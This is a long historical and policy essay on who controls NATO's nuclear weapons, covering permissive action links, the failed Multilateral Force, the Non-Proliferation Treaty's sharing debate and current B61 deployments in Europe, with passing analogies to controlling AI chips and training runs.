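A nuclear weapon has to receive certain electrical signals before it can arm. A permissive action link blocks those signals until someone enters the right code, so the weapon cannot arm even if the aircraft, the crew and everything else are ready. Guards try to keep people away from a bomb, while the link is designed to stop people who have reached it from arming it without the code, which can be kept in another country.

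The 1962 equipment included two kinds of lock. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock, which kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. For bombs that could not easily take this lock, the engineers proposed a mechanical combination lock that covered the socket for an arming plug, which a crew had to insert. The plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles and for a nuclear artillery shell would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. The programme had no equipment for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for front-line infantry, although its position near the front made it one of the easiest to lose.

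The lock changed the procedure for launching an allied alert aircraft more than it changed the layout of the base. The bomb could stay under the wing, with the host's sentries around it. If war came, a headquarters would send the release order and the combination to the American custodian, who would unlock the bomb so that the allied pilot could take off with a working weapon. If the pilot took off before the bomb was unlocked, he could drop it but not detonate it.

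It is less clear whether this met the legal objection. Section 92 forbade foreign possession, and an allied air force with a locked American bomb on its aircraft possessed the bomb in every ordinary sense, except that it could not detonate it. The lock made American control much more effective, but practice still did not match what officials had promised Congress in 1958. The host received no part of the code, so the lock gave it no veto.

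The earliest mechanical locks used a sequence of three numbers. Later ones used five so that the code could be divided between two people. Each would know half of the sequence, both would know the middle number, and neither could open the lock alone.

Dividing a code between two custodians leaves each of them with far fewer values to guess than a stranger has. A four-digit code has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible values. If each custodian knows a different two of the digits, neither can simply enter the code, but each has only 10 × 10 = 100 values to try, a hundredth of the number a stranger has. Adding a middle digit that both custodians know raises the total to 100,000 values but still leaves each custodian with only 100 to try.

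Designers therefore needed to limit the number of guesses. If a four-digit lock allowed, say, five attempts, a stranger would have a 0.05% chance of opening it, while a custodian who knew half the code would have a 5% chance. Longer codes also help. A custodian who knows half of a six-digit code still has 1,000 possibilities to try, and one who knows half of a twelve-digit code has a million.

The first American electromechanical locks, later classed as categories A and B, used four-digit codes. Crews entered the code for a category A lock through a portable electronic device, while category B locks could take it through a cable, which suited bombs on aircraft. Some late category B models limited the number of attempts, as did category C, which used a six-digit code. Category D accepted several kinds of code, including one that put the weapon into a training mode and another that disabled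 it. Category F has a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after repeated wrong entries.

Disablement partly achieves the purpose that Wiesner thought out of reach in 1962. A thief who keeps entering wrong codes ends up with a bomb that only a factory can repair, and custodians who expect to lose a base can disable its weapons without blowing them up. However, a custodian's mistake or a saboteur could also disable a weapon when its owner wanted to use it. The details of modern locks are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how long one would resist a state with its own nuclear engineers and plenty of time.

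### Delay and reliability

The military's main worry was that a lock might keep American troops from firing their weapons in a war. Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee that the Joint Chiefs saw some use for permissive links, but not on weapons strictly in American custody. He said that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that troops might be unable to fire if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. "We can be disarmed, in effect" by a device adopted in a hurry, he said.

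He had good reason to be concerned. Partridge's task force had warned in 1961 that command posts and communications in NATO Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the nuclear weapons before anyone could authorise their use. The committee had itself seen the telephone lines. Lemnitzer expected better communications to be working by the end of 1962.

Wiesner had already replied to the objection about delay. Troops were not allowed to fire without an order, he argued, so wherever a headquarters could send the order it could also send the number. The lock would delay only a unit that had lost contact, and such a unit had no authority to fire. This argument is persuasive as long as the order and the number are sent together, but it is weaker if every weapon has a different code, because headquarters must then send many numbers correctly in a crisis. Wiesner acknowledged that the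 procedure could be very simple or very complex, depending on how many codes there were and who held them.

Some officers also feared that equipment rushed into production would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the locks were simple and that specialists now generally agreed they would not affect a weapon's inherent reliability. He did not cite test results, and the locks were still what he called development-quality hardware. Holifield's committee wanted some operational experience with the locks before the government put them on all the weapons.

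To reassure the military, Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, higher headquarters could give the combination to the American custodian at the base, and the weapon would be as ready as it would be without a lock. But it would also be no better protected against the custodian, or against someone who forced him to reveal the combination. The government could hold the codes far away and risk being unable to release the weapons, or hold them close by and lose much of the benefit of the lock. Coded locks on AI chips would present the same choice. NSAM 160 ordered the locks but left open who would keep the codes.

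### Slow installation and the eight zeros

Wiesner estimated that the whole programme would be finished by August 1964, but the wider conversion of the American arsenal took decades. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, found that various shorter-range weapons still had no permissive action links, and fitting them took another two years. In 1981 about half of all American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks. The navy was the last service to convert, in 1996 or 1997.

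The best-known story about these locks is that for years the code was 00000000. It comes from Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert and former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the long-range missiles that the United States keeps in silos on its own territory. According to Blair, the air force's Strategic Air Command worried that the codes might not be available when needed, so it set them to eight zeros in every Minuteman launch centre. He said that until 1977 the crews' checklist included a step to confirm the zeros.

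Blair's claim concerned Minuteman missiles, not the bombs in Europe, which came under a different command and had different locks. NSAM 160 did not cover Minuteman. The air force also disputed the claim. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that it had told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The air force evidently meant this as a denial, but its statement could be true even if a launch panel had been set to zeros for years, as long as nobody used it to enable a missile.

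If Blair was right, Strategic Air Command had quietly given the code to the people the lock was meant to restrain, a step Wiesner had offered the generals as an emergency measure.

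## The Multilateral Force and the failed attempt at joint ownership

Coded locks tightened American control over the weapons in Europe but gave the allies no new say in their use. While engineers were designing the locks, American diplomats were working on a plan for NATO members to jointly own a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles. The Multilateral Force, or MLF, was NATO's only serious plan for collective ownership of nuclear weapons, and the allies never built the fleet.

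### Ships, crews and costs

Christian Herter, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, proposed the Multilateral Force to the allies in December 1960. He offered five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*. Kennedy adopted the plan in 1961, though he saw no urgent military need for it. In December 1962 he met Macmillan at Nassau and promised Britain Polaris missiles on condition that they became part of a NATO force. Two months later he switched the plan from submarines to surface ships, according to Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017).

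The new version had about 200 Polaris missiles on 26 or more ships, probably converted cargo vessels, according to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Either NATO or a consortium of the contributing members would own the ships and missiles. American submarines and British bombers would serve alongside them under NATO's supreme commander, but with national crews. Each country could withdraw its own forces if it believed its supreme national interests required it, but no single owner could have recalled a jointly owned ship.

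Each ship would have had a crew from several countries, making it hard for any one government to take the missiles for itself. Field Marshal Montgomery, the British wartime commander, told the House of Lords that this was "utter and complete poppycock". Time reported that he asked how a ship could fight with a crew part Portuguese, part Belgian and part Danish.

From June 1964 to the end of 1965, the US Navy tested a mixed crew on the destroyer Claude V. Ricketts. The ship sailed with 10 American officers and 164 American sailors, about half its normal crew, and West Germans, Italians, Greeks, Britons, Dutch and Turks filled the other places. According to doc.surf's *Multilateral Force*, Paul Nitze, then secretary of the navy, judged the project successful. The trial showed that sailors from seven countries could run a ship together, but it didn't test whether their governments would agree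 to fire its missiles.

The members would have shared the cost unequally. Under the 1964 plans, West Germany would have paid 40%, according to *Germany and MLF*, a commentary in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

### A veto for every member

The governments started from a rule that every member had to agree before the force could fire, but they never completed a charter, so the rule was never final. In April 1963 Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, referred to the plan's "rule of unanimity" in a discussion with Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state. That October the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece and Turkey set up a working group in Paris to settle the details. If all eight had joined and kept the rule, any one of them could have stopped the force from firing.

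So many vetoes would have made the force much less likely to fire. Suppose that in a crisis each of the eight governments had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to launch. The chance that all eight would agree is about 43% (0.9^8). The true figure might be higher, because allies under the same attack would probably tend to agree. But the Soviet Union could have concentrated its threats on the most nervous government, and a missile is not a very convincing deterrent if eight governments must consent to its launch within minutes.

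The United States insisted on keeping a veto. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), President Johnson required any charter for the force to make firing conditional on American consent. The members could reconsider the charter if the major nations of Europe one day united under a central authority able to make the decision to fire, but any revision had to be unanimous, so the United States could not lose its veto without agreeing to it.

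This meant the force could not settle either of the allies' main worries. The first was that the United States would not use its weapons to defend them. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, traces this doubt to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the missiles that followed, which exposed American cities to attack. An American president unwilling to risk those cities could also have refused to fire the joint force. The second was that the United States would fire against the allies' interests. A veto over 200 jointly owned missiles would not have prevented that, because thousands of American weapons in Europe would have stayed outside the force.

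Some American supporters hinted that the allies would get the illusion of participation while the United States kept control, according to The Harvard Crimson. It seems unlikely that Germany would have paid 40% of the cost on those terms. Its defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, spoke openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the force existed.

### Supporters and opponents

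The plan's strongest American supporters were in the State Department, led by George Ball, while Pentagon officials were sceptical. The plan was mainly meant to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. In February 1963 McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries, including China, could have them within ten years. Officials worried most about West Germany, and Alberque describes the force as a way to give the Germans a greater voice in nuclear decisions while ruling out a German bomb. Johnson also hoped an agreement would lead Britain to give up its independent strategic weapons.

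France opposed the force because it would strengthen American leadership of NATO, and because West Germany seemed to be siding with Washington over Paris. President de Gaulle was building a French nuclear force and did not want to put it under a shared command.

Britain's position was more mixed. Macmillan's government supported the plan at Nassau as a way to tie the United States to Europe and counter French influence. But it preferred bombers and submarines, and the switch to surface ships surprised it. Harold Wilson's Labour government, which took office in October 1964, disliked the prospect of German access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. It instead proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force made up mostly of British bombers and of British and American submarines, with a mixed-crew, jointly owned fleet as only one part.

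The Soviet Union feared that the American veto over the force would not last. Dobrynin told Rusk that the Germans would first try to remove it by replacing unanimity with majority voting. Von Hassel's remarks suggest that this fear had some basis. In December 1964 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said his country would regard the creation of the force "in whatever form" as a hostile act.

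Congress was another obstacle. Joint ownership of the warheads would have conflicted with Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act, so the administration would have had to ask Congress to change the law. The committee it would have had to persuade already believed that the allies had too much access to American weapons.

### How the plan ended

In April 1964 Johnson told the State Department to reach an agreement by the end of the year without forcing the plan on the Europeans. By December he had lost interest in the deadline, and in Memorandum 322 he ordered American officials not to press for a binding agreement. According to Alberque, Johnson leaked his own classified guidance to a newspaper so that both the Soviet government and the plan's enthusiasts in the State Department would know he was not pressing for one.

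He also came to think the British alternative was unworkable, because no terms would be acceptable to both Germany and Britain. Franz-Josef Strauss, a West German politician, joked that a fleet nobody had created had torpedoed another that had never sailed.

Historians disagree about when the plan ended and who ended it. Many date its end to the change in American policy in late 1964, but *Killing the MLF?* argues that officials in Washington and Bonn kept it alive well into 1966, and that Wilson's government deserves some of the credit for ending it. German acceptance came late, in September 1966, when Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told Johnson that nobody still expected a "hardware solution", meaning a share in the weapons themselves, as long as Germans knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy.

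### The Nuclear Planning Group

By then NATO had begun to develop an alternative based on consultation, planning and training, which officials called "software". McNamara proposed a special committee in the middle of 1965, and ten defence ministers first met that November. In February 1966 a smaller working group on nuclear planning met in Washington to discuss the Soviet threat, the available forces and the likely results of a nuclear war. Its members were American, British, German, Italian and Turkish. In April Johnson ordered his officials to draw up further proposals. According to a note in the official edition of the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*, his senior advisers, including Ball, agreed on the need to concentrate on consultation.

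NATO ministers made the arrangement permanent in December 1966. They created a Nuclear Defense Affairs Committee that any ally could join and a smaller Nuclear Planning Group for the detailed work. The Planning Group first met in April 1967, and the United States, Britain and West Germany had permanent seats. France, which had withdrawn from NATO's military structure earlier in 1966, took no part.

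The Nuclear Planning Group gave Germany and other allies regular access to American thinking and a chance to influence plans before a crisis, but it did not give them any weapons. Kristensen and colleagues point out that NATO owns no nuclear weapons and so has no authority to launch them, although NATO now says the group has a part in approving their use.

The allies' right to be consulted in a crisis was also limited. Under guidelines that NATO adopted at Athens in 1962, the United States would consult them before using nuclear weapons "if time permitted". Later procedures gave special weight to the views of the countries most directly affected, including those that would supply the warheads or aircraft and those from which an attack would be launched. Like the British understandings on American bases, these arrangements let a host state give its views but gave it no means of stopping a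 launch.

### Articles I and II

Giving up the joint fleet also removed the main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons undertake not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and not to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them. Under Article II, those states undertake not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to make or otherwise acquire them.

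The first American draft of the non-proliferation treaty, in August 1965, banned transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a jointly controlled fleet. The much stricter Soviet draft of September would have denied non-nuclear states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, an official on Johnson's National Security Council, feared that this wording would also prohibit NATO's existing arrangements. But he saw a possible bargain in which the Soviet Union would drop it if the United States gave up the MLF.

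In September 1966, Rusk and Gromyko agreed to have their officials jointly draft the two treaty articles. Over about a week in New York, the Soviet negotiators dropped their language against participation, access, training and the placing of weapons on allied territory. In return, the Americans accepted a ban on transfers through a group of states. Gromyko also agreed that the treaty would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them.

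Rusk told Johnson that the treaty text would not disturb existing arrangements or prevent NATO from creating a planning committee. Non-nuclear states could still take part in a multilateral body, as long as that body did not own the warheads. The treaty would therefore have allowed NATO to own ships jointly, but not the nuclear warheads they carried.

The Soviet government never endorsed the American reading of the treaty. In April 1967 American negotiators gave the Soviets a summary of their interpretations, including the claim that stationing weapons on allied territory was not a transfer, and received no comment. The United States made its interpretations public only in July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had signed.

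### Does nuclear sharing break the treaty?

NATO argues that both sides knew about nuclear sharing and negotiated the treaty's text to allow it. At treaty meetings in 2014, Russia began accusing NATO of violating the treaty. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, also called nuclear sharing a clear violation.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026), the most detailed recent legal study, finds that the treaty's text does not settle whether peacetime sharing is legal. Flying American bombs to Volkel was a "transfer" if the word means moving something from one place to another, but not if it means handing over possession or control, because the bombs stayed in American custody. "Control" is also unclear, because allies who discuss nuclear plans may influence how the United States would use its weapons but cannot direct their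 use.

The negotiating history supports NATO's position more than Russia's. Alberque, who worked for NATO but wrote in a personal capacity, concludes that Russia misreads the negotiations when it accuses NATO of violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union asked for wording against stationing and training but later dropped the request, and Moscow waited more than four decades to make its accusation at the treaty's meetings. Russia has since weakened its case by stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, which President Putin defended as the same practice as NATO's.

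But an understanding between two governments does not necessarily bind the other signatories. Hood finds no evidence that the full negotiating committee ever discussed the American interpretation, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of it. At least some governments could see what the text left out, though, because India complained at the time that the draft did not address stationing weapons abroad or training foreign troops to use them. In 1975 the treaty's first review conference declared that all parties had faithfully observed the two articles, although American and Soviet weapons were openly stationed abroad. Yugoslavia objected that the declaration hid serious disagreements.

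NATO's claim that the United States keeps custody of the weapons is a fairly good answer for peacetime, as long as that custody is real. It would have been a poor answer in 1962 for the bases where allied troops could have taken loaded bombs.

The argument is much weaker for wartime, because the plan is for the Americans to release the bombs to allied crews. In 1967 the United States answered that the treaty would no longer be "controlling" once there was a decision to go to war. Rusk and Gromyko had privately agreed that it would not govern a general war. But the treaty contains no such exception. It lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but only with three months' notice, which would be an odd requirement if the obligations lapsed when fighting began.

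Hood concludes that a wartime handover would breach the treaty. She also cites a 1985 declaration in which the parties spoke of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". This is weaker evidence than the treaty's lack of an exception for war, since the phrase describes a shared goal and does not mention war.

### An international body as key-holder

The MLF was never deployed, so it cannot show how an international body would behave if it controlled nuclear weapons. The negotiations do show how hard it is to make such a body independent of its members. NATO would have owned the ships, but it could not have decided on its own to fire their weapons. Firing would have required the consent of up to eight governments, including that of the United States.

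Joint ownership might have mattered more for withdrawing the weapons than for firing them. In 1963 the United States removed its missiles from Italy and Turkey after making a secret bargain with Moscow. It could hardly have done the same with ships that all the members owned. The fleet would also have spent much of its time in international waters, where no host state could send in its army to seize it, although it would still have needed ports.

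Outsiders had to trust the body's future rules as well as its current ones. The United States could point to its veto and to the requirement that charter changes be unanimous. The Soviet Union was not reassured, because a German government that already had sailors aboard and was paying much of the cost would be in a good position to ask for more control. A body that holds a key therefore needs a voting rule that is hard for its members to change, and it has to convince outside rivals that its members will not change it.

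Unanimity suited a body meant to prevent nuclear use, but a deterrent must also be able to fire quickly. This conflict would be less severe where delay does little harm, as might be true of a planned AI training run.

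## American B61 bombs at European bases today

NATO never acquired nuclear weapons of its own, but the older arrangement, in which American bombs are stored at allied bases for use by allied aircraft, continues on a much smaller scale. The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe in 1971. Starting in 1991, it withdrew all except air-dropped bombs. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 700 bombs remained after that withdrawal, 480 in 2000, and 180 around 2007.

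Roughly 100 American B61 bombs remain at European bases. All appear to be B61-12s, a version whose guided tail makes it more accurate. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, infer this from a January 2025 American statement that the new bombs were "fully forward deployed".

### Three layers of agreement

In the early 1950s the United States moved nuclear weapons into allied countries without special agreements about them, because it considered the existing agreements on the status of its forces abroad sufficient (Alberque 2026, *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*). It later negotiated more detailed agreements, and there are now three kinds.

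An atomic cooperation agreement lets two governments exchange secret information about nuclear weapons, which they must do before they can plan missions together or train allied pilots. Each agreement must go before Congress. The United States signed at least a dozen between 1957 and 1962, including one with Australia, which is not in NATO. These agreements do not allow the United States to store weapons in the partner's country.

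Storing the weapons requires a stockpile agreement, which covers their arrival, custody, security and safety, the terms for releasing them, building standards and the division of costs. A host that wanted a formal say over their use would have to seek it in this agreement.

A service-level agreement between the US Air Force and the host's air force then sets out the detailed procedures. The governments keep these agreements highly classified, but Kristensen and colleagues give some of the code names: Pine Cone for Belgium, Toolchest for Germany, Toy Chest for the Netherlands and Stone Ax for Italy.

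A country that stores bombs but does not intend to deliver them needs only the cooperation and stockpile agreements. Alberque argues that an ally with no bombs on its soil could have its aircraft certified to carry them under a modified service-level agreement alone, without asking Congress. But he also says the cooperation agreement is the one that covers training in delivery, so an ally that has not signed one might still have to.

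### In the vault at Kleine Brogel

Kleine Brogel is a Belgian air base whose F-16 fighters would carry American bombs in a war. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 10 to 15 bombs are stored there. Eleven of the base's aircraft shelters have a vault in the concrete floor, with an elevator that raises the bombs to ground level. Each vault has room for four bombs but normally holds one or two.

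Engineers designed this kind of vault in the 1970s to replace less secure bunkers. At Kleine Brogel the bomb is in the same building as the aircraft but no longer hangs under its wing, as some bombs did at allied bases in 1960. Anyone who seized the shelter would have to open the vault and then defeat the coded lock on the weapon.

The 701st Munitions Support Squadron of the US Air Force has custody of the bombs and is responsible for their physical security. The 703rd does the same job at Volkel, as do sister squadrons at Büchel in Germany and Ghedi in Italy. The Americans now seem to do more of the guarding than they did during the Cold War, although the bases still belong to the host countries. Pine Cone presumably sets out how Belgian and American guards divide the ground around the shelters. If Belgium turned against the arrangement, its troops could probably keep the Americans away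 from the vaults, but it is much less certain that Belgian troops could open the vaults.

The C-17A is the only American aircraft allowed to transport the bombs. Recent building work at Kleine Brogel includes a large loading pad for it, and a similar pad at Volkel has a high wall to hide what crews are loading. The pads would help the United States remove its bombs quickly if the host let the aircraft land.

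### Who can stop a strike

Suppose that during a war with Russia, NATO's commander wants a Belgian F-16 from Kleine Brogel to drop one B61. The procedures are secret, but NATO's public description and the older consultation rules suggest roughly the following sequence.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The commander or an ally proposes a strike, and NATO informs the other allies | Whoever is making the request, by dropping it |
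| Consultation | The Nuclear Planning Group considers whether to approve | Any of its 31 members, if approval requires consensus |
| Authorisation | The American president releases the bomb | The president and, on NATO's wording, the British prime minister |
| Transmission | The release order and code reach the 701st | American commanders, or an enemy who cuts communications |
| Preparation | The Americans raise and unlock the bomb, and ground crews load it | The American custodians or the Belgian ground crews |
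| Handover and flight | The Americans give up custody and a Belgian pilot takes off | The American custodians until the handover, then the Belgian government or the pilot |

The Nuclear Planning Group probably has the weakest veto. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that all the allies would agree unless one had already suffered a nuclear attack, and they doubt there would be time to ask during a nuclear exchange. They quote Desmond Ball, an Australian specialist, who wrote in 1989 that it was hard to imagine a system less able to respond in time than NATO's. The code would still open the lock if the president went ahead without the group's approval.

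Under the stockpile plan that NATO adopted in 1957, the president could also have shortened the sequence by delegating the decision to NATO's commander in wartime. The same officer might then have both requested and approved the strike.

According to NATO's factsheet, the British prime minister must also authorise a strike, which is odd because the bombs are American. The requirement may mean that each leader authorises their own country's weapons, since Britain assigns its nuclear submarines to NATO. But it comes straight after a description of allied aircraft carrying B61s. Taken literally, it gives the British prime minister a veto over a bomb at Kleine Brogel in Belgium and doesn't mention the Belgian prime minister. Britain has no custodians or aircraft at the base, so its refusal would prevent a strike only if the president respected it.

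The Belgian veto comes late but is stronger, because the aircraft will not leave without a Belgian pilot. A Wall Street Journal report, republished in the Hindustan Times as *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, describes any use under NATO sharing as requiring "dual permission" from Washington and the ally. That fairly describes a strike by allied aircraft, but at Aviano, an Italian base, American F-16s would carry the bombs. Italy would have no pilot to withhold and would have to rely on its formal rights or its control of the base. At Ghedi, Italy's other nuclear base, the pilots are Italian.

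A pilot might refuse a nuclear mission even if his government agreed to it. In 2008 the German defence ministry issued legal guidelines that forbade German soldiers to take part in using nuclear weapons, even though Germany trained pilots to use them. The 2018 revision reportedly dropped the prohibition.

Hosts can also try to end the arrangement in peacetime. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to remove the American bombs. Two of the three parties that formed the German government in 2021 had campaigned for removal, but their coalition agreement kept Germany in the arrangement. The debate largely stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

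### How many bombs, and where

Neither the United States nor the hosts publish the number of bombs at each base. Researchers estimate it from budget documents, satellite images and conversations with officials. The estimates below come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' 2025 survey.

| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s, with F-35As due from 2027 |
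| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados, with F-35As due from 2027 |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados, with F-35As to follow |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, which would have to fly in |
| Lakenheath, Britain | Uncertain | American F-15Es and F-35As |

Without Lakenheath, these ranges add up to 80 to 120 bombs; the survey's overall total is 100 to 120. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published a few months later by the same team, puts the total at about 100 and the number of host countries at "five-six". Alberque says only that there are fewer than 200. He counts 120 vaults at the bases that reportedly have bombs, with room for 480 bombs, so the number of vaults is little help in estimating the number of bombs.

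Most of the disagreement about bases concerns Lakenheath, a British base that the US Air Force operates. It had 110 B61s in the early 2000s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lakenheath Air Base Added to Nuclear Weapons Storage Site Upgrades* (2022), and the United States withdrew them around 2007. In 2022 an American budget document on upgrades to nuclear storage sites listed Britain. After Kristensen pointed this out, the following year's document omitted it.

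In July 2025 two American transport flights arrived at Lakenheath directly from Kirtland, the air force base in New Mexico with the largest American store of nuclear weapons. In *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment*, Johns (2025) considers the flights strong evidence of a nuclear weapons delivery. At least the first aircraft belonged to the force that transports nuclear weapons and avoided other countries' airspace, and Lakenheath tightened security at the time. In *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, Alberque has no doubt that the bombs arrived and thinks the United States deliberately left the operation visible.

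But the base was not ready, at least by the US Air Force's own standards. Johns found that a new security fence was going up around only ten aircraft shelters, although the air force had said it needed a permanent barrier around 22. The air force wrote in its budget request that, without the barrier, Lakenheath lacked the physical security to protect nuclear weapons from theft or sabotage. Work on a command post that the air force called essential to the nuclear mission was not due to start until August 2027.

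It would be strange for the air force to leave bombs at a base it had just told Congress it could not properly protect. But budget requests tend to exaggerate what the armed forces cannot do without the money, and a small or temporary deployment might not need everything in the request. Kristensen and Korda wrote in 2026 of "potential contingency storage" at Lakenheath, while the Financial Times listed Britain that June among the countries that already had American bombs. If Lakenheath has bombs, the European total may be around 120.

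### Turkey and Britain

Turkey stores American bombs at Incirlik but does not let the United States base fighter-bombers there permanently. Alberque writes that Turkey gave up its own nuclear mission in 1995. Kristensen and his colleagues think that Turkish F-16s still have a contingency role, as Greek ones do, although the United States removed its bombs from Greece in 2001. NATO counts seven members that contribute dual-capable aircraft, a total reached only by including Turkey and Greece.

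Incirlik has no aircraft on hand to carry the bombs. In a war, American aircraft would have to fly in and load them, or the United States would have to ship them elsewhere first. Turkey could therefore obstruct the bombs' use or removal by closing the base or its airspace, even though no Turkish pilot would be involved. The Pentagon has reportedly reviewed plans to remove the bombs because of security concerns.

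Britain gave up its own air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998 and now relies on submarines. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35As and join the sharing arrangement. It will base them at Marham, which has 24 disused vaults from the late 1990s and is about 30 kilometres from Lakenheath. Kristensen and Korda expect the mission to begin in the early 2030s, though their 2025 survey with colleagues put it in the mid-2030s.

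Britain will be the only host with its own nuclear weapons, but its pilots, like Belgian pilots, will need the American president's authorization to use the B61s. The British government will also be able to stop its aircraft from using them. Johns notes that a parliamentary committee raised concerns about what needing American authorization meant for British nuclear sovereignty.

### More aircraft and the October exercise

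On 2 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the United States was discussing wider nuclear deployments with its allies (relayed in Höller, 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*). According to the report, the talks were held through NATO and concerned which countries might host dual-capable aircraft. Poland and the Baltic states were the most interested. The aim was to reassure Europeans as the United States reduced its conventional forces. A source told the newspaper that no agreement was imminent.

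Alberque thinks new storage sites are very unlikely for now. Any new host would need cooperation and stockpile agreements. NATO also told Russia in 1997 that it had no intention of building nuclear storage sites in countries that joined later, such as Poland, although some analysts think that promise no longer holds since Russia annexed Crimea.

He expects NATO to certify more allied F-35As instead. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain have bought or ordered 213 F-35As that could carry the bombs. On his figures, eight other allies could add between 355 and 391. (His own total is higher because he counts Belgium's aircraft twice.)

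This would be a lot of aircraft for about 100 bombs, but Alberque argues that some would be under repair, short of crews or busy with conventional missions. He also worries that Russia could destroy all the bombs and the aircraft assigned to carry them by striking seven bases. He wants NATO to be able to scatter them across many more airfields early in a crisis. Dispersal would take the bombs out of their vaults and spread the American custodians over many sites, so control would depend more heavily on the coded locks.

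Certifying more allies would also weaken each host's veto. If a dozen air forces could carry the bombs and Belgium refused to, the United States could turn to another country's pilots, as long as it could get the bombs out of Belgium.

NATO rehearses the nuclear mission every autumn in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2026 exercise began in Italy on 13 October with 17 countries and no live weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (2026). Most of the activity took place around Aviano and Ghedi, as Ion reports in *NATO începe un exercițiu nuclear de amploare* (2026). Germany sent three Tornados to Aviano, and Romania sent three F-16s that can carry only conventional weapons.

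The Steadfast Noon scenario is secret, but military experts cited in Antena 3's *NATO începe manevrele nucleare anuale Steadfast Noon în Italia. Participă si România* (2026) say that crews usually practise moving dummy bombs from the vaults to the aircraft and loading them. The exercise therefore tests the final steps of the sequence, which depend on cooperation between American custodians and allied crews, but it can't show whether 31 governments would agree in time.

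About two weeks earlier, Russia had warned NATO that it might use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to cut off Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO's director of nuclear policy, Nassima Barrows, said the exercise was a planned annual event that gave Russia no reason to misjudge the situation (Teodoreanu, 2026, *NATO trimite un mesaj Moscovei*). In Italy, member of parliament Angelo Bonelli said he would ask the government to explain what was happening at the bases. The defence minister offered to answer and pointed out that governments with different politics had hosted the exercise before.

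### France's "forward deterrence"

Since March 2026 France has offered its neighbours a nuclear arrangement outside NATO, which President Macron calls "forward deterrence". French Rafale fighters that can carry nuclear missiles would deploy to allied countries, and France and its partners would build shared systems for early warning, intelligence and secure communications. Ten countries have joined, according to the Hindustan Times: Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Greece, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Italy declined.

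France alone decides whether to use its weapons, and it supplies the missiles and the nuclear-armed aircraft. A partner could refuse to let Rafales land on its territory, but France could launch them from home. No partner therefore has a veto like the one Belgium gets by supplying the pilot.

A minister from one participating country joked that the French would let the partners take part as much as the Americans do. That may be true of consultation, but France has not created a common forum for it. It holds talks with each partner separately, through ten steering groups, and the partners' defence officials phone one another to compare what the French have told them.

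French control helps the plan win support in France, where even Marine Le Pen's far-right party has implicitly endorsed it. But it leaves the partners dependent on whoever is president of France. Le Pen leads the polls for the spring 2027 election, and some analysts warn that her past warmth towards Russia would make the plan less reassuring. If a new president changes policy, the partners have no key or pilot of their own to rely on.

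### Russian weapons in Belarus

Russia's arrangement with Belarus looks more like NATO's. Russia has supplied launchers for nuclear-capable Iskander short-range missiles and trained Belarusian crews to use them. It has also trained pilots to deliver nuclear bombs from Belarusian Su-25 aircraft. The pilots' training apparently took about two weeks in April 2023, whereas certification for NATO's nuclear mission can take months or years.

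A depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus, is probably the intended storage site for Russian warheads. Satellite images show new fences, checkpoints and a rail station there. A department of the Russian defence ministry would guard the warheads, much as American squadrons do at NATO bases. President Putin said in June 2023 that the first warheads had arrived, but in late 2025 Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether any were in the country or whether Russia meant to send them only in a crisis.

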